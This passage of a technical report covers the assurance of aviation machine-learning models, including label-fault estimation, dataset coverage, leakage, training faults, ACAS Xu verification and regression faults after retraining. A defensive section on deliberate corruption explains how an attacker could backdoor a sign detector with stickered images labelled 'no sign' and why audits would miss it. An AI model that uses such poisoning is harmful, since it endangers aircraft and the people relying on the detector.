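Suppose reviewers recheck 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find none wrong. If the true label-fault rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A common shortcut for this bound is to divide 3 by the number of labels checked.

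The calculation assumes that the reviewers chose the labels at random from the whole dataset and would have noticed every wrong one. Developers can test the reviewers by planting some wrong labels. If the reviewers find 45 out of 50, they detect about 90% of wrong labels, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

The limit also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 2% of the images show dusk, the sample contains about 60 dusk images, and finding no wrong labels among them supports only a looser limit of about 5% for dusk images. In a dataset of a million images, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong labels, and all of them could be on dusk images.

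When reviewers do find faults, capture-recapture can estimate how many they have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two people independently review the same set of labels. One finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 faults appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 60 faults. If she also found half of all the faults in the set, her 50 imply a total of 100:

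*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults, so about 20 remain. Because these counts are small, the estimated total has a standard error of about 8, and the number remaining could easily be as low as 5 or as high as 35.

This method assumes that nobody changed the labels between the two reviews, that the reviewers worked independently, and that both lists contain only real faults. It also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the set contains another 40 wrong labels on images so dark that neither reviewer notices the sign. Both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140. When some faults are hard for both reviewers to find, the method underestimates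 how many remain, and the images with those faults may well be difficult for the detector too.

### How label faults affect a failure estimate

A wrong label in the test set can hide a misprediction. If an image contains a sign but both the label and the model indicate "no sign", the test records a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues give a formula that allows for this:

*p*(SRF) ≤ *p*(SRF_ds) + *p*_lf

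SRF is a safety-related failure of the model, here a missed sign. The left side is the true probability of such a failure within the intended conditions of use. *p*(SRF_ds) is the probability of such a failure according to the dataset's labels, and *p*_lf is the probability that a label is wrong.

Kläs and colleagues derive the formula by dividing the true failures into those that the test records and those that it does not. Recorded failures occur at a rate of at most *p*(SRF_ds). An unrecorded failure requires a wrong label, so unrecorded failures occur at a rate of at most *p*_lf. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. This is deliberately pessimistic, but they consider it unreasonable to assume that the model does equally well on correctly and incorrectly labelled images, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too.

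In one example, a car must recognise stop signs with at most 0.002 missed signs per image, and this must be shown with 99.99% confidence. If all the labels are correct, the model passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. If up to 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, label faults could account for half of the allowed miss rate, so the model must have fewer than 64 misses.

Finding no faults in an audit of 3,000 labels would support this rate of 0.1% with only 95% confidence. For 99.99% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 9,200 labels without finding a fault. If the label-fault rate were 0.2%, it would equal the target, and no amount of testing on this dataset could show that the model was good enough.

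The emergency braking system has a much looser target, since Pai allows its network to miss up to 10% of signs in single images. A label-fault rate of 0.1% hardly matters against that target, but a rate of 6%, as in ImageNet, would use up more than half of the 10%. For functions with stricter targets, test-label quality may limit what developers can show more than model quality does.

### Coverage gaps

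Reviewers can find wrong labels by checking a random sample of the dataset, but the sample cannot reveal images that nobody collected. To find those gaps, developers compare the dataset with the operational design domain.

The developers first turn the domain into a list of parameters and divide each into intervals. The sign detector might have four levels of light, five types of weather, five distances, five viewing angles and three sign designs. They use the records stored with each image to assign it to a combination of these values, then count the images in each combination. Combinations with few or no images are possible coverage gaps.

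The number of combinations grows quickly, and this example already has 1,500 (4 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3). To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of signs in each combination, developers would need about 30 independent test images per combination, or 45,000 in total, even if the detector missed no signs. Developers can instead require that every pair of values occurs together, such as dusk with rain or rain with a long distance. There are only 192 such pairs, but a weakness that appears only at dusk, in rain and at a long distance could go undetected.

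The comparison also requires records of light and weather, which the runway images of Dario and colleagues lacked. More fundamentally, the list contains only the parameters that the engineers thought of. If nobody considered wet pavement reflecting the aircraft's lights, the dataset can fill all 1,500 combinations without including an image of it. No complete list of relevant conditions exists, so nobody can calculate what proportion of them is missing.

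The MLEAP team tested many ways of assessing whether data are complete (include all the relevant conditions) and representative (include them in the same proportions as in service). They tried most methods on small datasets first, then on larger ones with similar tasks, and finally on three aviation applications. These were aircraft damage detection, speech recognition for air traffic control, and ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions.

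The check of the ACAS Xu data comes closest to a check against a parameterised domain. The data consist of about 94 million combinations of six quantities, including the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft. The MLEAP team set out the values they expected for each quantity, then compared the data with them. The distances ran from 499 to 185,318 feet, which the team considered adequate for a limit of 200,000 feet. They judged the range of speeds for the approaching aircraft inadequate because it started at zero, and they had taken 30 feet per second as the lowest realistic speed.

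The team then divided the distances into four risk classes. The class above 2,000 feet, which they had called "safe", contained 95% of the data, while the class from 1,001 to 2,000 feet contained none. EASA's report treats this as a mistake in the choice of classes rather than a serious gap in the data. That seems right, since an aircraft approaching at 1,000 feet per second covers 2,000 feet in two seconds. The team still refused to redraw the classes to fit the data, because the classes should come from knowledge of the application. If developers adjust the domain until the dataset covers it, comparing the two can no longer reveal gaps in the data.

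The team compared the speakers in the speech data with the people who would use the system. About 25% of the samples came from women, who made up 4.9% of the pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians in the team's reference. Among pilots, 5.6% of the samples came from women, close to the reference of about 5%, but among controllers the share was 49.5%, against a reference of about 20%. The team could not assess accents in the same way because it had no figures for how often each accent occurs in aviation.

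They rated the share of female controllers as inadequate, although a surplus of women's voices may not harm a speech recogniser. This illustrates a conflict between completeness and representativeness that EASA's report also acknowledges. Developers have to over-represent rare conditions in the training data, or the model may not learn them. But a test set for estimating the failure rate should follow the operational profile, or developers should weight its results accordingly. The sign detector might therefore need 20% dusk images in its training set but only 2% in its test set.

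Another method looked for combinations of attributes with too few examples. It found too few samples from women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, and from several speaker roles. Developers can use these results to choose which groups to test or record, but the findings on roles are less reliable because many samples had no known role.

The photographs of aircraft damage were harder to assess because few such records existed for them. The lightning dataset contained only 37 images, including three for testing. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each marked area of damage to two numbers, then plotted the results. The points for lightning damage were widely scattered, and the team could not tell whether the images poorly represented a narrow range of damage or a wide one.

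Adding 20 artificially altered versions of each lightning image made the points fill the plot much more evenly, which EASA's report describes as a sign of improved completeness. However, another measure suggested that the alterations spread out the existing information without making the images more complex. Since all the new images came from the same few lightning strikes, they probably made the model less sensitive to changes in the picture but could not have added a new type of damage to the data.

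Some of the other methods were less useful. An analysis of how the examples lie within the model's internal representation was inconclusive, and the statistical tools did not work with numerical representations of speech. The team concluded that no single method was sufficient and that measuring a dataset's completeness or representativeness in absolute terms remained an open problem. They recommended using the operational design domain to plan data collection and the trained model's results to find what the plan missed.

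To diagnose a coverage gap, developers find out why the images are missing. The camera crew may have worked only by day, or a quality filter may have discarded dark images. The correction depends on the cause, because new dusk images would not help if the filter removed them again. Developers can record more images, create artificial ones or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. Artificial images are quick to produce, but developers need real ones to confirm that the model has learned the condition rather than the peculiarities of the simulation.

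### Injecting faults into training data

Developers can also introduce faults on purpose to see how much they matter. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson, 2023) used this method to test coverage. Its models predicted how long a chemical compound takes to pass through a laboratory instrument. The study used two datasets, of 876 and 870 measurements, and compared gradient boosting with support vector regression.

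In one experiment, Rahal and colleagues kept 20% of the data for testing and removed the training data in steps of 10% until only a tenth remained, retraining the models each time. In another, they removed only one class of compounds, those that had lost sulphur atoms. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and measurement, and the share of the variation that each model explained. In most cases, models with more training data withstood the changes better. Gradient boosting did better than support vector regression on small training sets. The mean squared error was more sensitive to the missing data, so they consider it the more useful measure.

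The data and models are unlike those of the sign detector, so the results do not show how many airport images are enough, but the same method could be used. Developers could remove dusk images in steps, retrain the detector after each step, and plot the miss rate at dusk against the number of dusk images left. If the miss rate is still falling steeply with all the available images in use, more dusk images will probably help. If it has levelled off, the cause of the remaining misses is more likely to be the labels, the model or the camera.

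Experiments with wrong labels need more care, because random faults could make a sign detector look much more robust than it is. Northcutt and colleagues report that some earlier researchers considered label faults in training data a minor concern, partly because deep networks seemed naturally robust to them. They also point out that artificial label faults do not reproduce those in real datasets. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 sign images, 200 of them taken at dusk. If developers change 200 randomly chosen labels to "no sign", about 98% of the dusk labels remain correct. If they instead change the labels of the 200 dusk images, none remain correct. The label-fault rate is 2% in both cases, but only the second dataset trains the detector to ignore signs at dusk.

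### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage can give developers false confidence in a model that needs correction. The model may have learned particular images instead of the general appearance of a sign, and developers cannot detect this with the leaked test images.

Video makes leakage especially likely, because consecutive images are almost identical. Suppose the developers have 200 taxi runs with 100 images each and randomly assign 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. The chance that at least one of a test image's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The test then mostly measures how well the detector performs on scenes that were in its training data.

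Developers can search for copies and near-copies across the sets to verify that this has not happened. Northcutt and colleagues found unnoticed duplicates in Caltech-256, a well-known dataset. In the dent photographs, the MLEAP team's software found no exact duplicates but reported near-duplicates for 3.9% of the training images and 0.9% of the test images. These are separate counts for each set, so they do not show whether any test image has a near-copy among the training images.

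Developers should check where and when each image originated as well as compare the images themselves, because two images from the same taxi run can look different and still share the weather, the camera settings and the sign. They should also divide the dataset before creating altered versions of an image. Otherwise, some versions may end up in the training set and others in the test set.

Leakage can also happen through the developers' decisions. If they repeatedly adjust the detector after testing it on the same images, they gradually adapt it to the test set, even though the training algorithm never uses those images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why larger networks reproduced the label faults in ImageNet, since researchers had long chosen network designs by their scores on the original labels. Developers can detect this leakage only if they have recorded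 every use of the test set.

Developers can check for leakage by comparing the detector's score on test images that have close relatives in the training set with its score on those that do not. A large difference suggests that leakage has inflated the result, although the images without relatives may also be more difficult. Developers can correct the leakage by dividing the data by taxi run, or preferably by airport, so that related images stay together. If enough unrelated test images remain, they can delete the others and recalculate the score without retraining. If they have used the whole test set to make decisions, they need a new one.

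Dividing the data in this way also shows how little independent evidence there is. In the example, the test set still has 4,000 images, but they come from only 40 taxi runs. A confidence calculation that treats the images as 4,000 independent trials will give an upper limit on the failure rate that is much too low.

### Deliberate corruption

An attacker can add images to the training set, or change the labels or content of images already in it. They could do this at a labelling contractor, in a public dataset or in the developers' own storage. Delseny and colleagues leave cybersecurity out of their white paper, but a corrupted example affects training the same way whether someone changed it by mistake or on purpose. However, an attacker can choose the examples that do the most damage and are the hardest to find.

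An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding pictures of No Entry signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and labelling them "no sign". The detector learns to associate the sticker with the absence of a sign but still recognises ordinary signs. It passes its tests because the test set contains no stickers, and it fails when someone puts a sticker on a real sign.

A random audit gives weak protection against a small number of corrupt images. Suppose 50 of a million training images are corrupt. A random sample of 3,000 will contain 0.15 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 86%. Reviewers would have to check about 58,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. They would also have to recognise it as corrupt, which an attacker can prevent by making the label look plausible.

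After the audit finds no faults in 3,000 labels, the developers can still correctly say that the fault rate is probably below 0.1%, since the true rate here is 0.005%. A low rate of accidental faults usually does little harm because the faults are spread over many different conditions. But an attacker can concentrate a few faults on one condition and then bring that condition about, so the harm from deliberate faults depends little on their rate.

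The other ways of finding label faults have similar weaknesses. Confident learning may miss the corrupted labels because a model trained on other images with the same sticker will predict the same labels. Capture-recapture fails if neither reviewer can recognise the corruption. The correction to the failure estimate does not help either, since it relies on test images resembling those in service, and an attacker can make them differ.

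Developers therefore have to control where the data come from as well as inspect them. They can restrict who may change the dataset, record every change and have a second contractor label some of the images. They can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since the developers computed it, but it does not detect labels that were already corrupt when a contractor delivered them.

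If developers find an example that an attacker has corrupted, they diagnose the fault by tracing the example to the person, supplier or computer it came from. Correcting that one example is not enough, because the attacker may have corrupted others that nobody can recognise. It is safer to discard everything from the same source, or return to a copy of the data from before the attack, and then retrain the model. If that source supplied most of the dusk images, discarding its data will leave a coverage gap that the developers have to fill.

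## How are faults in training found and removed, and what does a correction disturb?

When developers retrain the sign detector on corrected labels and new dusk images, the training run can introduce new faults and change answers that were right before. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that an inadequate learning process can cause unintended behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent.

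### Mistakes, unsuitable choices and chance

Some training faults are ordinary programming mistakes. For example, the developers might load the colour channels in the wrong order, so that red signs reach the network as blue. The program would still run, because the algorithm fits the weights to whatever data it receives. The test score could look normal too, since the test images pass through the same loading code. The mistake would show up only when the aircraft's software supplied the colours in the right order. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case from an interview with a developer, who had loaded data with the channels first instead of last and still did not understand how the program had run.

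Other faults are unsuitable choices in code that works as intended. If only 1% of the taxi images contain a sign, a network that always answers "no sign" is right 99% of the time, and its loss will already be low if the loss function counts every image equally. Badly scaled initial weights can make the adjustments unstable. A network whose training stops too early has not yet learned to recognise faint signs, and one trained for too long may have memorised the training images. The model can also be too large. One interviewee's team started with at least four layers in each half of their network, then found that half as many worked better. Another interviewee reported that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by one or two orders of magnitude affected accuracy by up to 10% to 15%.

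Comparing the code with what its author intended can reveal a programming mistake but not an unsuitable learning rate or other setting. Nobody knows the best learning rate for a new task in advance, so developers have to train with several values and compare the results.

Chance makes these comparisons harder. A random seed is a number that determines all the random values in a run, including the starting weights and the order of the images. Delseny and colleagues point out that the algorithm may settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment improves even though better weights exist. Different seeds can lead to different minima. Even if neither run contains a mistake, two runs of the sign detector might each miss 80 of 4,000 test signs but share only 50 of those misses, so that each detector misses 30 signs the other finds.

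The random seed affects how developers judge corrections, though it would be odd to call it a fault. If five runs with the old settings but different seeds miss between 70 and 90 signs, a single run with a new loss function that misses 75 doesn't show that the new function is better. The developers need several runs with each loss function before they can attribute a difference to the change.

### Which faults developers report

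Humbatova and colleagues built their taxonomy from 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 issue reports and proposed changes on GitHub, and 311 recorded code changes. Only 149 of these 1,059 items concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 instances. The final taxonomy has 375 instances of 92 types, in five groups: training (the largest), the model, its inputs, the use of graphics processors, and the use of the software library.

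The online material and the interviews gave very different pictures. These are the five most frequent types from each source, with one type on both lists:

| Fault type | Online items | Interview mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape of a data array | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input to a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong use of the library | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong shape of input to a method | 6 | 0 |
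| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |

People probably ask for help online when a program stops with an error message, which a wrongly shaped array often causes. The faults from the interviews mostly degrade the model without stopping the program, which makes them more worrying for an aircraft. In a separate survey of 21 developers, 95% had encountered faults in training data. Of those, 61% rated the faults critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix.

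The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but its counts are not failure rates, because they reflect what people posted or remembered. The interviewees also worked in many fields. New fault types also appear as network designs change. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) examined 555 faults in networks that use attention, which weights the parts of an input by their relevance to one another. More than half came from mechanisms that only these networks have. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) therefore combines attention-specific categories with five older ones, which cover matters such as the loss function and learning rate.

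### Testing the model and testing the tests

After training, developers usually verify the network by testing it on held-out images. If the sign detector misses far more signs than expected, the cause could be a poor learning rate, a programming mistake or a shortage of data, and the score does not show which. Developers can narrow down the cause by training the network on just ten images before the full run and checking that it learns to reproduce all ten labels. A network with millions of weights should do this easily, so a failure suggests a mistake in the code or a badly chosen setting.

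A good score is reassuring only if the test set would have exposed a bad model, which mutation testing can check. In ordinary software, engineers plant a small fault in a program to create a "mutant" and see whether their tests fail. The share of mutants detected indicates how thorough the tests are. For machine learning, developers alter the training data or the network's structure, retrain, and check whether the test results become clearly worse.

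For example, developers could remove all the dusk images from the training set. If the test set contains only ten dusk images, the retrained detector can miss at most ten more signs at dusk, which is less than the spread between the ordinary runs above. The tests then fail to detect the mutant, which shows the developers that they need more dusk images for testing. Because results vary by chance, each mutant has to be trained several times. Fifty mutants with ten runs each would require 500 training runs.

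The mutants also have to resemble real faults. Humbatova and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight published ways of producing mutants before training, including wrong labels, missing data and removed layers. Seven matched a fault in the taxonomy, but together they covered only 6 of its 92 types. Researchers had also proposed altering the weights of a trained network, which takes much less computation because it requires no retraining. Humbatova and colleagues found no real fault of this kind and considered these mutants very artificial.

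None of the eight alters a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) classified 25 defects from a benchmark of real faults, and unsuitable hyperparameters were the most common type, with seven. Developers could therefore have a test set that detects every mutant of the early kinds and still not know how well it detects the faults they make most often.

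### Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks

Testing checks a model only on the inputs that somebody tries, whereas formal verification attempts to prove that the model has a property for every input in a given range. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

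Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

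Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so a wrong advisory can lie between any two tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead wrote ten required properties as mathematical constraints and searched for inputs that violated them.

One property requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The constraints place the other aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading. One aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more. The solver looks for an input that meets all these conditions and for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, making it the advice. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves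 that none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

The difficulty comes from the networks' 300 hidden nodes. Each computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*), so it is either inactive, with output zero, or active, with output *z*. If all 300 states were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method can handle. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to try one by one.

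Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues developed, avoids most of them by temporarily allowing a node's output to be inconsistent with its input. One of their examples has an input *x*, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output equal to their sum. The solver checks whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. It starts with all values at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the first node's output to 0.5, which is inconsistent with that node's input of zero. It repairs this by changing the input to 0.5, which requires *x* = 0.5. The second node then has an input of −0.5 and an output of zero, so all the values are consistent and the solver has found a solution without trying the nodes' active and inactive states separately. On the real networks, it tried the two states separately only for nodes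 that it had already repaired five times.

The solver proved six of the ten properties for every network they applied to. One of these, about an approaching aircraft, took just under eight hours to prove for 42 networks. A seventh property held for 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on four others. It also ran out of time on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. That property covers almost the whole input range.

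The two remaining properties produced counterexamples. One required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may recommend a turn even for a distant aircraft. The engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was evidently in the property. The other property required a single network to advise either "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

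A counterexample shows that the model and the property disagree at one point, but engineers still have to decide which is wrong. The counterexample does not show how large the failure region around that point is, how often aircraft will encounter it, or whether the failure comes from the data, the network's size or ending training too early. Diagnosis starts from the counterexample, much as it would from a failed test.

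Proofs are also limited by rounding and by the size of the network. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they acknowledge that rounding prevents a full guarantee. They also show that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that with every known method, the time needed in the worst case grows explosively with the size of the network. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes this growth to the separate cases that each node creates. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks, the type used in the sign detector.

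Even with a faster solver, engineers could not write the sign detector's main requirement as ranges of pixel values. They can state local robustness instead. A network is robust at an image *x* if it gives the same answer for every *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount δ. Katz and colleagues tested this on one ACAS Xu network at five points. Three were robust up to δ = 0.1, the largest value tested, while the other two lost robustness between 0.025 and 0.05. For the sign detector, a proof of local robustness would mean that slight noise cannot hide a sign it detects in the original image. The proof would not help with a dusk image in which the detector misses the sign, because a network can be robust while giving the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

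### Tracing mispredictions to their causes

Developers usually start diagnosis by grouping mispredictions, as Fahmy and colleagues did with their heatmaps. Once they have a cluster of signs missed at dusk, they can look for the training images responsible. The direct method is to remove one image from the training set, retrain, and see whether the detector now finds the signs. Testing a million images this way would take a million training runs, and the effect of a single image would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

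An approximation that needs less computation compares weight adjustments. For a missed sign, the developers calculate which changes to the weights would correct the answer. They then calculate the changes that each training image produces and look for images that push the weights the opposite way. These are likely to include dusk signs with the label "no sign". The method can find harmful examples, but it cannot find a coverage gap, which is caused by missing examples. It also cannot find an unsuitable loss function or stopping point, because these faults do not correspond to particular images.

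Developers have to diagnose such choices by experiment, changing one thing at a time and repeating each run with several seeds. If the dusk misses persist with every seed, chance is not the explanation. If there are fewer misses when the loss function gives more weight to signs, the old loss function at least contributed. In the earlier experiments by Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, several different changes often repaired the same model equally well, which suggests that this method can be inconclusive. Repair records have the same ambiguity. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigned several fault types to a model when its repair had changed several things at once, such as the loss function and the last layer's activation function. Simple diagnostic rules that link symptoms to root causes can help, but those in *Why Attention Fails* together identify only 33% of attention-specific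 faults.

### Ways of correcting a trained model

The most common correction is to add suitable images and retrain. If no more dusk images are available, the developers can give the existing ones more weight. The training algorithm then reduces a weighted average of the losses:

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. If 2% of the images show dusk and each has a weight of 10 instead of 1, dusk accounts for 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or about 17%, of the total weight. Weighting requires no new images, but it multiplies the influence of any wrong dusk label by ten, and the network may memorise the few dusk images it has.

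The developers can train a new network from random weights or continue from the existing ones. Continuing is faster and may preserve more of the old behaviour. But if they continue with dusk images alone, the network can become worse at recognising signs by day, so they need to mix in the earlier images.

A more direct method, used by Sohn and colleagues, is to change selected weights without retraining. This resembles correcting a line of code, but each weight has more than one function. A weight that affects results on dusk images will usually affect results on daylight images too, so the developers have to test the whole range of conditions again.

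ACAS Xu limits such side effects by using 45 separate networks. Retraining the one that disagreed with the lookup table doesn't change the other 44, so their proofs remain valid. The retrained network's earlier proofs no longer apply because they were about its old weights. The engineers have to prove again that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, even though the correction concerned a different situation. The sign detector has only one network, so the effects of a correction can't be confined in this way.

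### Regression faults

A regression fault is a misprediction that retraining introduces on an input the earlier version handled correctly. TIGARS, a research project on autonomous road vehicles, found a clear example in a deep neural network trained to classify computer-network sessions as clean or an attack (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*).

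One study divided about a million sessions from a public dataset into three parts. It used the first 40% to train a network, added another 40% to retrain it, and kept the rest for testing. Both versions of the network were tested on the same 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly.

The 784 new mispredictions are fewer than 0.5% of the test sessions, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a very small proportion, but they are nearly half of the mispredictions that remained after retraining. Judging by the published accuracies, retraining reduced the total from about 3,900 to about 1,700. It must therefore have corrected about 3,000 mispredictions, introducing roughly one for every four it corrected. These proportions are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded, but an engineer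 who looked only at the accuracy would not see how much the failure region had changed.

The experiment is limited as evidence about avionics because it used records of network traffic, not images, and the retraining doubled the dataset rather than correcting a particular fault. Some of the 784 mispredictions may also come from chance rather than from the new data. Developers could check this by retraining several times on the original data with different seeds and counting how many correct answers change. Still, the result does not seem peculiar to network traffic, because retraining changes the weights, which affect all inputs.

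Bloomfield and colleagues also found regression faults in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. Retraining improved the ensembles on average, but they then misclassified some inputs they had previously classified correctly. This can easily happen with a majority vote. If only two of three networks recognise a sign and retraining makes one of them miss it, the ensemble misses it too.

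Higher average accuracy is not enough when one component has to cover for another. In an autonomous vehicle, a camera-based network and a laser sensor may both look for obstacles, and the network may recognise a kind of obstacle that the laser misses. If retraining removes this ability, both channels miss that kind of obstacle, even though the network's accuracy has risen. Bloomfield and colleagues had not studied whether this happens in practice, but they could not rule it out, and they knew of no theory that guarantees the benefits of retraining outweigh its regression faults. For the braking system, the other channel is the pilots, so a new version that misses signs in the same conditions as they do would offer less protection than one would expect from its score.

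The effect of a correction also depends on where the aircraft operates. At the two airports in the earlier example, the detector missed 60% of signs at dusk and 5% in all other conditions. Suppose retraining reduces the miss rate at dusk to 20% but raises it on wet pavement by day from 5% to 15%. At the northern airport, where 10% of the images show dusk and perhaps 20% show wet pavement by day, the overall miss rate falls from 0.105 to 0.085. At the other airport, where the shares are 2% and 40%, it rises from 0.061 to 0.093. Both rates are now below Pai's limit of 0.1, so the correction may well be worthwhile, even though the detector performs worse at the second airport than before.

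### Limiting the damage

Developers can detect regression faults by running the old and new versions of the model on the same images and listing every answer that changed from right to wrong. They should examine the list by condition, because 80 new misses spread across all conditions may matter less than 20 on wet pavement. In the TIGARS experiment, a rule that allowed no regression faults would have meant giving up about 3,000 corrections to avoid 784 new mispredictions.

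A simple way to reduce regression faults is to train perhaps ten candidates with different seeds, discard those that do not correct the original fault, and choose the one with the fewest regressions on the validation set. This requires about ten training runs instead of one, and the chosen candidate may not have the highest accuracy.

Developers can also include the old version in the loss function:

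*L* = *L*_new + λ · *D*

*L*_new is the ordinary loss on all the training images. *D* measures how far the new network's outputs differ from the old network's on the images that the old one answered correctly, and λ sets the weight of this difference. With λ = 0, this is ordinary retraining. As λ increases, the new network keeps more of the old answers but is less able to learn the correction, so some of the gain in accuracy may disappear. Developers have to choose λ by experiment, and they can preserve old behaviour only on images like those in the training set.

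A third option is to keep both versions and report a sign if either detects one. The combined detector finds every sign that the old version would have found, but it also repeats the false detections of both versions. If each version wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images without one, the combination does so in up to 2%. It also needs about twice the computing power, which may be hard to provide on an aircraft.

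### What the old version's record is worth

After a correction, strict standards don't let developers count the old version's successful tests and service as evidence for the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the general safety standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too severe, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, but they admit it is hard to calculate how much the old evidence is still worth.

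The answer depends on the type of change. If engineers add an independent safeguard to a system, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one failed too. Its failure probability then cannot be higher, whatever the operational profile. Keeping both versions of the sign detector works like this for missed signs. Retraining does not, because regression faults put new inputs into the failure region. The change in the probability of a misprediction is

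*p*_new − *p*_old = Pr(new mispredictions) − Pr(corrected mispredictions)

and both terms on the right depend on the operational profile. The developers can therefore claim an improvement only with some degree of confidence. Salako and colleagues suggest limiting this confidence by how often similar corrections have made a system less reliable. If one of the developers' last 20 retraining runs made the detector worse in service conditions, they could hardly claim more than about 95%, and 20 runs are a small basis even for that.

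Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what such confidence is worth. They use the probability of failure on demand, meaning the probability that a system fails when it has to act. For the braking system, a demand would be an approach to a No Entry sign. Let *p*_old be the known failure probability of the old version and *c* the confidence that the new version is no worse. The expected failure probability of the new version then has the limit

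E(*p*_new) ≤ *c* · *p*_old + (1 − *c*) · 1

The first term covers the case where the new version is no worse than the old one, so its failure probability is at most *p*_old. The second covers the case where it is worse and, without other evidence, might fail on every demand. With *p*_old = 0.01 and *c* = 0.95, the limit is 0.0095 + 0.05, or about 0.06, six times the old value. Most of this comes from the 5% doubt, so a more reliable old version would hardly lower it. Even if the developers were certain of the improvement, the limit would be 0.01, so they could claim only that the new version was as good as the old one.

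The assumption that a worse version fails every time is very pessimistic for a retrained detector. If other evidence ruled out a failure probability above 0.1, the 1 in the formula would become 0.1 and the limit would fall to about 0.015. Testing the new version is the obvious way to get this evidence, but the developers need images that they did not use to find or correct the fault.

Combining fresh tests with the old record also requires care. Littlewood and colleagues show that, once the new version has passed some tests, it is optimistic to assume that it has the same range of possible failure probabilities as the old one, even if it is certainly no worse.

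For instance, the developers might believe that the old version has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing on 1% of demands. They apply the same belief to the new version and then test it on 1,000 demands without a failure. A system with a failure probability of 0.01 would pass all these tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the expected failure probability drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. But retraining may have only partly corrected the weakness, reducing the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001, which makes the remaining failures harder to find by testing. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 passes 1,000 tests about 37% of the time, so the expected failure probability after the tests is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than 600 times higher.

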